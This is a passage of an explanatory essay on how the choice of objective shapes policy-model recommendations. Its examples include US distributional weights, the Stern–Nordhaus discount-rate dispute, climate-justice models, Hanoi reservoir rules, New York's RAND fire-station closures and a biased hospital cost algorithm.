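A *distributional weight* sets how much a dollar counts according to the recipient's income. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget adopted a weight equal to median income divided by the recipient's income, raised to the power *η*, with *η* set at 1.4. A dollar then counts as $2.64 for someone on half the median income and as 38 cents for someone on twice the median. These weights reflect only the assumption that an extra dollar benefits a poorer person more, so someone who also gives priority to the worse-off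 would want a steeper scale.

### One wall and two districts

Suppose a £5 million wall can protect either a rich district or a poor one, and the median income is £40,000.

| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Homes protected | 100 | 300 |
| Damage avoided | £12m | £6m |
| Damage avoided minus cost | £7m | £1m |
| Weight, with *η* = 1.4 | 0.57 | 2.64 |
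| Weighted damage avoided | £6.8m | £15.8m |

Plain cost-benefit analysis favours the rich district by £7 million to £1 million. Weighting the benefits reverses the ranking, and so does counting homes.

The reversal depends on who pays. If the money comes from national taxpayers, the cost is the same whichever district gets the wall, so only the benefits affect the ranking. OMB required agencies to apply the same weights to costs as to benefits, so a poor household's costs also count for more. If each district had to pay for its own wall, the weights would apply to the net gains, which are £7 million for the rich district and £1 million for the poor one. The weighted gains would be about £4.0 million and £2.6 million, and the original ranking would stand.

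The standard reply from economists who prefer the plain sum is to build the wall where it avoids the most damage and leave inequality to taxes and benefits. If the wall is nationally funded, the rich district could pay the poor one £6.5 million of the £12 million and keep £5.5 million, which would leave both better off than if the poor district got the wall. This is a good argument if somebody makes the payment, but a flood authority usually has no power to order it. Without it, residents of the poor district get neither the wall nor the money.

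### Circular A-4, 2023 to 2025

American agencies could use such weights for just under 15 months. OMB published a new Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023, replacing a 2003 version that asked agencies to describe effects on different groups separately. The new version let an agency present a weighted total as its main estimate or as a supplement. The agency also had to show the traditional total, and it could not use the weighted total as its main estimate if the traditional one was more informative.

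OMB argued that the traditional total also uses weights: "Any approach to estimating aggregate net benefits uses distributional weights." Adding up dollars gives every dollar a weight of one. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4 Preamble* presented the revision partly as an update to reflect two decades of new knowledge.

Supporters of the weights said that the traditional method was itself biased. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a report by Daniel Acland, argues that weights put everyone's costs and benefits on an equal footing. *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* similarly argues that, for public spending, the old guidance could lead to choices that were highly inequitable and did not even maximise welfare.

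Blomquist objected in *Advice on Guidance*, his peer review of the draft, that the main estimate should use conventional market values, with the effects on particular groups shown alongside. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Using Distributional Weights in Circular A-4 Would Encourage Wasteful Rent-Seeking* (2023) warned that interest groups would spend money competing for favourable treatment. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) points to practical problems with models and data. These matter in the case of the two districts because the ranking depends on who finally bears the cost, and OMB itself noted that a manufacturer's costs may end up with its customers, workers or owners.

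In a 2023 comment for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Mary Sullivan objected that weights imply a scientific precision while "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". OMB had said much the same about the traditional method. Both were partly right. A plain sum does contain a weight, and few readers would notice it. But 1.4 is an estimate of how quickly money loses its value to people as they get richer. Even if the estimate is exactly right, whether a government should maximise total utility is a separate value judgement, which a reader who sees a decimal from the economic literature could easily miss.

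President Trump ended the arrangement on 31 January 2025, when he ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version. He gave the cost and complexity of federal regulation as his reasons and told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). He did not mention distributional weights, so it is hard to know whether they influenced the decision. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal spending, whose 2023 version had the same weights.

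Howard Beales had predicted something like this in another comment for the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). He wrote that if officials presented policy judgements as technical modelling choices, the circular would probably be rewritten repeatedly "as the political winds blow". His prediction held up well, although returning to the 2003 version also restored the policy judgement that a dollar counts the same whoever has it.

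Some critics doubt that the method suits tax and transfer rules at all. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want the White House to stop requiring this analysis for such rules. The food-aid example suggests why, since a plain sum of gains and losses comes out near zero when a rule mainly moves money from some people to others, however much they gain or lose.

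### How to weigh different objectives

An objective function with several aims needs weights between things such as lives, homes and working days, as well as weights between people. A discount rate is a further weight, based on when something happens. Analysts do not always have to supply these numbers. Sometimes they only need to find the value at which the answer changes, such as the £1,200 a year per house in the invented town. Economists call this *break-even analysis*.

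OMB gives an example of a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. Pollution also makes 100,000 people ill enough to stay at home for an average of two days a year, but nobody has put a price on those 200,000 days or knows how many the rule would prevent. If the rule prevented all of them, it would break even if preventing a day of illness were worth $50. The break-even value would be $100 if it prevented half of them and $500 if it prevented a tenth. An official can decide whether preventing a day of illness is worth at least $100 without naming an exact value.

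The same approach would have made the argument over 1.4 somewhat less heated. The poor district ranks first whenever *η* is above 0.63 if national taxpayers pay for the wall, but only when *η* is above 1.77 if each district pays for its own. A council that knew this could argue about whether *η* should be above or below the relevant threshold, which is a much easier question than what its exact value should be. This works less well with many weights, since each one's break-even value depends on all the others.

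### Goal or constraint?

The same value can have very different effects depending on whether a model treats it as the objective or as a constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two models of a city's transport that both include money and access. In one, private companies maximise profit under a contract that requires a certain level of service in low-income neighbourhoods. In the other, a public agency maximises access within a budget.

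Suppose the contract requires four buses an hour in a neighbourhood where each bus loses money. The company will run exactly four, because a fifth would lower its score. The agency will add buses as long as they improve access more than the same money would elsewhere, and it will tend to spend its whole budget. A constraint has no influence once a plan satisfies it, so a value expressed as a constraint usually gets only the minimum required.

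But a constraint also prevents trade-offs that an objective would allow. If access were one term in a weighted score, a large enough profit elsewhere could outweigh the loss of every bus in the neighbourhood. Constraints are therefore better for legal rights and minimum standards, and probably for anything else people would refuse to trade away. For example, requiring every measure to be legal would have kept the illegal ones out of Barnett and her colleagues' results, whatever the weights.

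An objective can also give one value too much weight. A transport department that minimised only road deaths would close the roads. Similarly, Laufer and his co-authors point out that the safest car is one that never moves, though carmakers advertise safety as their highest aim.

### Which decisions are open?

Choosing a decision variable involves an assumption about who is in charge. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a regulatory fine as a single number to be set. Actual fines result from hearings, negotiations and appeals, and the model leaves out the people who take part in them. It is also built on the assumption that the regulator should decide the fine.

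Dividing up decisions can hide good options even when nobody disputes who is in charge. Laufer and his co-authors describe a transport authority that has to set a road toll and decide whether to reserve a lane for shared cars. The two affect each other, because the toll changes how many people drive and the lane changes how many share. Suppose the time saved, in thousands of hours a week, is as follows (the figures are invented):

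| | No reserved lane | Reserved lane |
|---|---|---|
| Low toll | 10 | 8 |
| High toll | 9 | 14 |

The city now has a low toll and no reserved lane. The team responsible for lanes finds that reserving one would lower the saving from 10 to 8, and advises against it. The team responsible for tolls finds that a high toll would lower the saving to 9, and advises against that. Both teams have optimised correctly, but the city is never told that a high toll and a reserved lane together would save 14.

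Decisions can also affect each other over time. In the policing example, each day's patrol plan may be the best one given the arrest records. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain that extra patrols can raise the number of arrests in an area whether or not it has more crime. If the developers then retrain the software on those arrests, it will assign still more patrols there. The model treats crime records as outside the police force's control, but the force partly produces them.

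### Should a government write its objective down?

People have to make all these choices explicit before a computer can start, and they disagree about whether that is good for politics. Supporters argue that people can challenge a written formula. A resident who reads that the town is maximising "damage avoided" can ask why it is not counting homes. It is much harder to question a minister's overall judgement this way. Some scholars apply this argument to bail. A court system could have an algorithm predict reoffending and require it to release equal proportions of different groups. The algorithm might still do better than judges, and everyone could see what the system was for.

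Diane Coyle warns in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that algorithms need precise goals, while political compromise often depends on leaving goals vague. In the pandemic, for example, governments offered emergency loans to businesses. One politician might have wanted to save jobs and another to get the money back, but they could agree on who was eligible without settling which aim mattered more. The designers of an algorithm that ranks applicants have to choose whether it scores them on number of employees, chance of repayment or some mixture. Similarly, people who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines, but they might never do so if they first had to agree on a formula for the purpose of prison.

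Coyle's longest example supports her only in part. When Britain cancelled school exams during the pandemic, teachers submitted predicted grades and ranked their pupils, and an algorithm adjusted the results. It gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years. A brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record could therefore lose a university place. The algorithm left out small classes because they had too few observations, so many pupils at expensive private schools escaped the downgrading. After several days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

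As Coyle says, preventing grade inflation school by school was incompatible with treating each pupil fairly, and the algorithm forced a choice between them. She also notes that the government had not stated its aim publicly beforehand, and that if it had, statisticians might have warned about the consequences. The algorithm's objective was exact, but the public had only a vague idea of it. The main advantage of a written objective is that people can object in time, and keeping this one unpublished lost that advantage without preserving the compromise. Publishing the formula in the spring would have caused an argument, but probably a less damaging one than the argument in August.

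Coyle doubts that publishing a formula can resolve conflicts where people already distrust the police or the welfare office. Even a published formula is hard to challenge if only specialists can read it.

Her argument is strongest against systems that make the decision themselves or return a single recommendation. A council choosing between the two districts does not need an agreed objective. One councillor may vote for the poor district because it has more homes, another because its residents have less money, and a third because she represents it. The computer can rank the options by each measure separately, and the councillors only have to agree on which wall to build. Officials could likewise rank the applicants for emergency loans once by jobs and once by the chance of repayment. If there is money for 1,000 loans and 700 firms are in the top 1,000 on both lists, the politicians can approve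 those 700 without agreeing on why, and argue about who gets the other 300 loans.

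## How much does a different objective change the recommendation?

Different objectives can lead to many of the same choices, as the two rankings of loan applicants did. Researchers can measure this overlap in real decisions by keeping the simulator and the options fixed, changing only the objective, and comparing the recommended policies. Climate economists have argued longest about such comparisons, mostly over a single number.

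### A dollar in 100 years

Most of the damage from burning coal today will come decades or centuries from now, while the cost of burning less comes at once. To compare the two, economists use a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. The standard formula is:

```
r = δ + η × g
```

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, the same number that sets distributional weights. Together they make a dollar count for less if the people who get it will be richer. The other term, *δ*, gives less weight to the well-being of later people simply because they live later.

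In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. He set *δ* at 0.1% and *η* at 1 and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. His best-known critic was William Nordhaus of Yale. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth*, a textbook chapter, puts Nordhaus's rate at 4.3%, with the same allowance for growth but a *δ* of 3%. Suppose today's emissions will cause $1 billion of damage in 100 years. Its value today is:

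```
at 1.4%:   $1 billion / 1.014^100  =  $249 million
at 4.3%:   $1 billion / 1.043^100  =  $15 million
```

A government using Stern's rate would therefore spend up to $249 million now to prevent the damage, while one using Nordhaus's rate would spend up to $15 million.

Growth explains little of this gap. At 1.3% a year, people in a century will be about 3.6 times richer, so each dollar of damage to them counts as about 27 cents, and both economists accept this adjustment. Stern's *δ* then reduces the 27 cents by another two or three cents, while a *δ* of 3% reduces it to about one and a half cents.

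Stern used a positive *δ* only because future people might not exist. His rate of 0.1% allows for roughly a one-in-ten chance that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus based his figure on market interest rates, which reflect how people trade their own present consumption against their future consumption. CORE Econ reports the objection that being impatient about one's own consumption is no reason to care less about other people. With a *δ* of 3%, one person's well-being today counts as much as that of 19 equally well-off people in a century.

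The choice of discount rate matters much less over short periods. A dollar of damage in ten years is worth 87 cents today at Stern's rate and 66 cents at Nordhaus's. That difference could still change a close decision about flood pumps, but it would rarely turn a good project into a terrible one.

### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern recommended deep, immediate cuts in emissions. His review estimated that unchecked climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, and perhaps 20% or more. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, favoured what he called a ramp, with modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Both wanted a price on carbon, but Stern's was $311 per ton of carbon, while Nordhaus's started at about $17 and rose to $270 by 2100.

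To find the source of the disagreement, Nordhaus used his own model, DICE, which links population, economic growth, emissions, warming and damage. It computes the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest discounted total of well-being. He ran it three times, changing only the discounting. The third column below applies the formula with 2% growth to show roughly what each run implies.

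| Run | *δ* and *η* | Discount rate at 2% growth | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard version | 3% (falling slowly over time) and 1 | 5% | $17.12 |
| Stern's *δ* | 0.1% and 1 | 2.1% | $159 |
| Stern's *δ* with a higher *η* | 0.1% and 2.25 | 4.6% | $19.55 |

The second run used a different *δ* but the same climate science and damage estimates, and the price rose more than ninefold. The recommended emissions cut became 50% in 2015, compared with only 14% in the standard version even in 2050. Nordhaus concluded that Stern's recommendations depended "decisively" on the discount rate. That is mostly right, but the second run's price was still only about half of Stern's. Nordhaus could not identify the reason for the remaining gap because the two men used different models. In *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy*, Espagne, Perrissin Fabert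 and colleagues (2012) looked for causes other than discounting.

The third run treats generations almost equally, as Stern wanted, yet its carbon price hardly differs from the standard version's. With *η* at 2.25, a dollar loses its value much faster as people get richer, and later generations in the model are a good deal richer. So equal concern for future people does not by itself imply a high carbon price. The recommendation depends on *δ* and *η* together, and two people with quite different ethical views can end up with nearly the same policy.

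Nordhaus chose 2.25 because it fits observed returns on investment. But anyone who accepts it as an ethical judgement should also apply it to income differences between people alive today. A dollar would then count as $4.76 for someone on half the median income, compared with $2.64 under the weights that American agencies briefly used. Since poor countries are likely to suffer much of the damage from warming, weights like these could push the carbon price back up. DICE treats the world as a single region, so it cannot show this effect.

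Nordhaus also argued that a near-zero *δ* has absurd consequences. If scientists discovered a fault in the climate that would reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards, he calculated that Stern's method would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He quoted the economist Tjalling Koopmans's warning against choosing a rate before knowing what it implies. Edenhofer and Kowarsch take a similar view of goals in general. The example counts against Stern's *δ*, but the alternative of valuing one person's well-being as highly as that of 19 people born later seems at least as hard to accept.

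His most practical suggestion was that governments that want to keep warming below a dangerous level should set that limit directly, as a constraint, and look for the cheapest way to meet it, instead of arguing about the discount rate. This is more transparent than choosing a low rate to get the same result, and it moves the argument to the limit itself, which voters probably find easier to discuss than *δ*.

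### What later models recommend

The US government has since changed its official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide several times. According to the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, the estimate was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. (Stern's $311 per ton of carbon is about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide.) The Cato Institute attributes much of the change to discount rates. The Trump administration also changed the objective by counting only damage inside the United States.

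Nordhaus's model now gives results somewhat closer to Stern's. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, report a much higher carbon cost and a lower optimal temperature than earlier versions did. Mirova Research Center's *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, an asset manager's summary of the work, puts the new optimum at 2.6°C of warming by 2100, down from 3.6°C. The update changed the climate science and the damage estimates as well as the discount rates, so the new results can't be attributed to the objective alone.

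Better estimates of damage can also settle part of the dispute. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher damages than earlier studies of this kind. With central values for both damages and discount rates, the best level of warming was below 2°C. On these estimates, the economic case for deep emissions cuts no longer needs the very low discount rate it seemed to need in 2006, though the exact carbon price still depends heavily on the rate.

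### Climate policy under different principles of justice

Discounting compares people who live at different times. A climate model also has to compare people who live in different places, and most models add up everyone's well-being. A single total hides who gains and who loses. *Enabling assessment of distributive justice through models for climate change planning* (Jafino, Kwakkel and Taebi, 2021) reviews ways to make models show this.

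Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built a model called JUSTICE for this purpose. It divides the world into 57 regions and lets the user change the social welfare function while the economy and the climate behave as before. The team has compared four principles:

| Principle | Emission cuts | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the largest total well-being | less deep than under the prioritarian principle | regions share them fairly evenly |
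| Prioritarian: extra weight for the worse-off | fast before 2050, and warming stays below 2°C | mainly developed regions |
| Egalitarian: priority for the worse-off plus a penalty for inequality | similar to the prioritarian path | regions share them more evenly |
| Sufficientarian: no region below a poverty line | slow at first, then fast from about 2050, with the most warming by 2100 | much as under the utilitarian principle |

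The utilitarian and prioritarian recommendations differ most among the policies that do best on temperature. The utilitarian version places most of the burden on sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and little or none on Russia. The prioritarian version shifts the burden to the United States, Canada, Russia and Europe.

*Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* (Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel, 2026) compares the effects of value judgements with those of uncertainty about facts. Value judgements explained more than half of the variation in how far the model cut emissions by 2050. Uncertainty about population and economic growth came second, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions came last. Social and economic uncertainty mattered more towards the end of the century. *Navigating the black box of fair national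 emissions targets* reports a similar pattern for countries' fair shares of emissions, with values mattering most in the short run.

The "more than half" figure depends on the range of values the researchers tried, and a narrower range would explain less. Discounting also complicates the comparison of principles. The utilitarian objective in JUSTICE includes a discount rate, because such models usually have one, but the prioritarian objective apparently does not. Some of its deeper cuts may therefore come from greater concern for later generations rather than for poor regions.

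The sufficientarian result needs even more caution. JUSTICE sets its poverty line at $1.25 a day and applies it to the average person in each region. A region's average can be well above that line while millions of its people live below it, so the principle may have little effect in the model. *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios* argues more generally that theories of fairness between individuals may not hold for regional averages. Two objectives with the same name can also evidently lead to very different policies. *Accounting for distributive justice in Integrated Assessment Models*, a thesis from the same university, found that sufficientarian strategies performed very well in another model, RICE, and that the best strategies kept warming to 1.5°C.

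The utilitarian principle can be more generous to poor countries than some alternatives. Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues compared it with minimising the cost of cutting emissions in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*. Maximising total well-being led to a lower peak temperature and better outcomes for human development, because it takes account of how much a given cost hurts people who are already poor.

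*The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) applied several fairness principles, including "polluters pay" and ability to pay, to one model of a European electricity system with no net emissions in 2050. The fair distribution of generating capacity across the continent differed significantly from one principle to another.

### Four ways to protect Hanoi

The objective can matter just as much over a single rainy season, even when the people writing it agree on all the values. The Red River flows through Hanoi behind dikes 13.4 metres high. Reservoirs upstream hold back monsoon floods, generate electricity and store water for farms. Keeping them fuller generates more electricity but leaves less room for floodwater.

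Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, kept one model of the river and its four largest reservoirs, and searched for operating rules under four versions of the same aims:

| Version | How it scores a rule |
|---|---|
| Worst case | average each of 50 simulated 20-year periods, then take the worst period |
| Worst 1% | simulate 1,000 single years and take the result that only 1% of them are worse than |
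| Average | average the 1,000 years, but score high floods as in the worst 1% version |
| Average and steadiness | the same, and also minimise the variation in electricity from year to year |

The worst-case version was supposed to be very cautious. Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted conservative rules, and the national flood committee suggested a formula in which damage rises very steeply once the water at Hanoi passes 11.25 metres. The other three versions minimised the height of a once-in-a-century flood and required it to stay below the top of the dikes. The researchers then tested all the rules on 100 times as many simulated river flows and scored them on every version's objectives.

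Several of the "cautious" worst-case rules failed to protect Hanoi from a once-in-a-century flood. They kept the reservoirs too full, which helped them do well on electricity under every version of the objective. They were chosen despite the flood risk because damage was averaged over the years before the worst case was picked. Suppose one rule causes $1 million of damage every year for 20 years, and another causes none for 19 years and then a disaster costing $20 million. Both average $1 million a year. Picking the worst of 50 such averages does not help much, because each one already spreads the damage from any disaster over all 20 years.

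The worst 1% rules protected the city and had low damage even by the worst-case version's own formula, but they produced less electricity in an average year. The rules from the average version produced more electricity and also did fairly well in bad years for generation, but their flood protection was worse on the new river flows than in the original search. Adding steadiness as an objective was an inefficient way to get steady production, since the steadiest rules lost more average output than the worst 1% rules did.

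The worst 1% and average versions showed similar trade-offs between electricity, farming and floods, so an official could have used either to learn which aims conflict. But the choice of version would have mattered for picking an operating rule, because the rules performed differently.

Some of the failure was statistical. The worst-case version used only 50 simulated periods, and its flood score was so unstable that some rules that scored poorly in the search did relatively well in the retest. But the formula also failed to express what officials wanted. They had helped write it and wanted caution about floods, but the mistake in putting that aim into mathematics would have been hard to spot by reading the formula.

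### Running rival versions side by side

Quinn and colleagues therefore recommend their procedure as a routine check. Analysts write several plausible versions of the objective, search for good policies under each, and score every policy by every version. They then look at what the policies do. In Vietnam, this last step showed that a compromise rule from the worst-case version relied on one of the smaller reservoirs for flood protection. The large reservoirs filled and had to spill water towards Hanoi while space elsewhere was still unused.

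Kwakkel, in *Climate justice and equity in integrated assessment models*, suggests using the same check to look for policies that rank among the best under every social welfare function. It can be tried on the three invented policies X, Y and Z, which the utilitarian, priority and maximin functions each ranked differently. The table shows each policy's score as a share of the best available score:

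| Policy | Utilitarian | Priority to the worse-off | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 94% | 18% |
| Y | 89% | 100% | 73% |
| Z | 74% | 94% | 100% |

Policy X looks risky to anyone who is unsure about the right principle, because it does very badly under maximin. Policy Y is the natural compromise because it never ranks below second, but a council that wanted the highest guaranteed share would narrowly choose Z, whose lowest share is 74% compared with Y's 73%. These shares are also hard to compare, since losing a tenth of total well-being is not the same as losing a tenth of the worst-off group's. The check rules out X but leaves the council to choose between Y and Z.

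In *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) fixed a carbon budget that would keep warming below 2°C and looked for ways of dividing it that hold up under both utilitarian and prioritarian principles. They report that such policies can bridge the gap between policymakers with different views. This is encouraging, but negotiators would also want to know how much each side has to give up.

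Pelz's *JustMIP* describes a wider comparison, now under way, in which several modelling teams will add neglected considerations of justice to their own models. This should help separate the effects of a principle from the quirks of the one model that uses it.

Side-by-side runs take a lot of computing time. The four versions in the Vietnamese study took about 2.1 million hours. Such runs also compare only the versions that somebody thought to include. If all four had ignored fishing villages along the river, they could have produced similar rules that were still bad for the villages.

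### Sensitivity auditing

The statistician Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues have proposed a broader check called *sensitivity auditing*. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and records how far the results move. An audit also examines why somebody built the model, what they assumed, and whether they asked the right question. Saltelli and his co-authors set out seven rules in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), whose title refers to the use of Latin to intimidate people who cannot read it. Here they are in paraphrase, with a question that each might raise about a carbon price:

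| Rule | Question about a carbon price |
|---|---|
| Do not use mathematics to impress | Does the decision need a model this complicated? |
| Hunt for hidden assumptions | Which numbers did the modellers choose, and which did they measure? |
| Do not shrink or inflate the uncertainty | How reliable are the damage estimates after 2100? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before your critics do | What is the price at other discount rates? |
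| Be transparent | Can outsiders run the model? |
| Do the right sums | Should the model add up the whole world's gains and losses at all? |
| Explore the uncertain assumptions thoroughly | What if the discount rate and the damages both change? |

Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had already examined Stern's review in this way in 2010. Stern's team had published its sensitivity analysis in a postscript, after critics attacked the discount rate, which is the situation the fourth rule is meant to prevent. Saltelli and d'Hombres argued that the analysis was also too limited, and that a fuller one made the estimated costs of climate change too uncertain to settle the dispute. Their criticism of the calculation does not imply that cutting emissions was a bad idea.

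Nordhaus had already made a related complaint, which the fifth rule would later cover. He wrote that it was virtually impossible for outsiders to understand the review's detailed results, and that no independent experts had appraised its methods before publication. His own three runs were much easier to follow, but they do poorly on the seventh rule because they changed the discounting and kept the damage estimates fixed, and later studies raised those estimates considerably.

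In 2006, an auditor could have told British ministers that much of the difference between the two economists' carbon prices, $17 and $311, came from a judgement about future generations. The ministers had at least as much right to make that judgement as either economist. An audit does not produce a better carbon price, and it requires an auditor with enough access and independence to ask awkward questions.

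## Whose interests and knowledge are missing from the data and the model?

Comparing rival objectives does not help people whom every version of a model leaves out. This can happen when analysts measure a harm by a poor proxy, have too little data on some groups, make wrong assumptions about how people will behave, or drop a value because they cannot score it.

### New York's fire stations

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. Some fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year, almost once an hour. In 1968 the city and RAND set up a joint institute, whose analysts worked with the fire department until 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's account, since Kolesar was one of the analysts.

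A fire service exists to save lives and property, but deaths are too rare to be an easy measure of how well a set of stations is working. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, were already discussing whether internal measures of performance could serve as proxies. The team chose response time, meaning the time a company takes to get from its station to the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, who have campaigned against the models since the 1970s, describe the main formula:

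```
response time = k × √( A / (C − U) )
```

*A* is the area of a neighbourhood, *C* is the number of companies in it, *U* is the number out on other calls, and *k* depends on how fast they drive. The analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of fire hazard. A neighbourhood with faster responses than others in its class could lose a company.

Suppose two neighbourhoods in the same class each cover four square miles, and *k* is two minutes per mile (the figures are invented):

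| | Crowded tenements | Quieter streets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies available | 16 | 4 |
| Response time | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Response time after closing one company | 62 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Serious fires a year | 2,000 | 100 |
| Extra delay, added up over all fires | 66 minutes a year | 31 minutes a year |

The rule closes a company in the tenements because responses there are twice as fast. If it took the number of fires into account, it would close one in the quieter streets instead, even with response time as the only measure. Average response times also hide the nights when most companies are already out. If 14 of the 16 tenement companies are out, closing one leaves one available instead of two, and the response time rises from 2.8 minutes to 4. The real models were less crude than this example, and a later one used past alarm frequencies.

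Response time also covers only the period until firefighters reach the alarm box. According to Wallace and Wallace, getting water onto the fire takes another two to ten minutes, and longer in crowded tenements. The measure left out how fast a fire spreads, how many people it kills or makes homeless, and what happens when one fire delays the response to the next. Thomson (2012), in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes the analysts' 1975 statement that they presumed faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

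The most serious flaw was probably that some districts had fast responses partly because they were dangerous. The city had put many companies in the tenement districts because those districts had many fires, and in 1968 the firefighters' unions had forced it to open 16 more, mostly there. The extra companies shortened response times, so these districts looked as if they had more companies than they needed. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. Of 26 companies that the city closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

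### Which stations closed, and what followed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the team's 1975 paper. These companies served poor, mainly Black and Puerto Rican districts such as Brownsville and the South Bronx. The city made more cuts as it ran out of money. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations and ten permanently disbanded companies by 1978, while Thomson reports the critics' count of 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975.

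People made several of the decisive choices. According to a New Politics review of Joe Flood's *The Fires*, the least busy fire companies were in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and in councilmen's neighbourhoods. The fire chief, John O'Hagan, had RAND compare companies in poor areas only with one another. The analysts proposed putting more firefighters on duty in the evening, when most fires happened, but the firefighters' union blocked it. Political decisions had therefore ruled out some alternatives before the models ranked possible closures. When neighbourhoods and the union sued, the strength of the analysis helped the city win.

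One South Bronx neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wallace and Wallace argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and worsened a related epidemic of abandoned buildings. Penguin Random House, Flood's publisher, goes further, attributing the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely to cuts based on RAND's models.

The analysts rejected the accusations. In *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), the Wallaces questioned the analysts' competence and professional responsibility. Chaiken and colleagues answered in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations in reply to a paper that barely mentioned New York. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still presented the project as an exemplary case of high-impact work.

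RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) gave a better answer to the criticism of the proxy. It examined 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. In nine cases out of ten, the share of fires that were serious when the first company arrived increased with the distance it had to travel. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5% per mile. Distance matters, but this evidence appeared almost five years after the first closures. The fires also predated the closures, so the study cannot show how the reduced network coped when several companies were out at once.

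Historians have added other causes. According to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* largely blames landlords. Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* reports that new insurance plans offered high payouts on buildings that were losing value, so a fire could be profitable. The historian Daniel Immerwahr doubts that landlords were behind most of the arson. According to Social Policy, he cites observers at the time who put the landlords' share at 20% to 40%. In an extract from his review, published by Bunk as *Did Racial Capitalism Set the Bronx on Fire?*, he describes tenants who heated their flats with ovens and electric heaters after owners cut services, scavengers who burned buildings for the metal, and tenants who hoped to move into public housing. Flood thinks that most were ordinary fires that the city allowed to get out of control. The reviewer in New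 Politics accepts much of this but objects that Flood leaves out racism, arguing that officials could hardly have watched for so long without it.

The publisher's claim is too strong. Alarms had been rising for years before 1972, and the city closed companies where fires were most common, so a further rise there would not by itself show that the closures caused it. But the closures could still have done harm even if the fires had other causes. A fire from a faulty heater may destroy one room if an engine comes quickly and a whole building if it comes late, so cutting fire protection probably did more harm in a district with cold flats and dishonest landlords than elsewhere, though how much more is still unclear. However many lives and homes were lost, the city failed seriously by making the cuts without estimating those losses first.

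### Health costs in place of health

Researchers have measured the effect of a poor proxy in medicine. American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital, along with the scores that one widely used tool gave them. The software did not use race. It predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated the patients with the highest predicted costs as those with the greatest need.

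The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Possible reasons for the lower cost include poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

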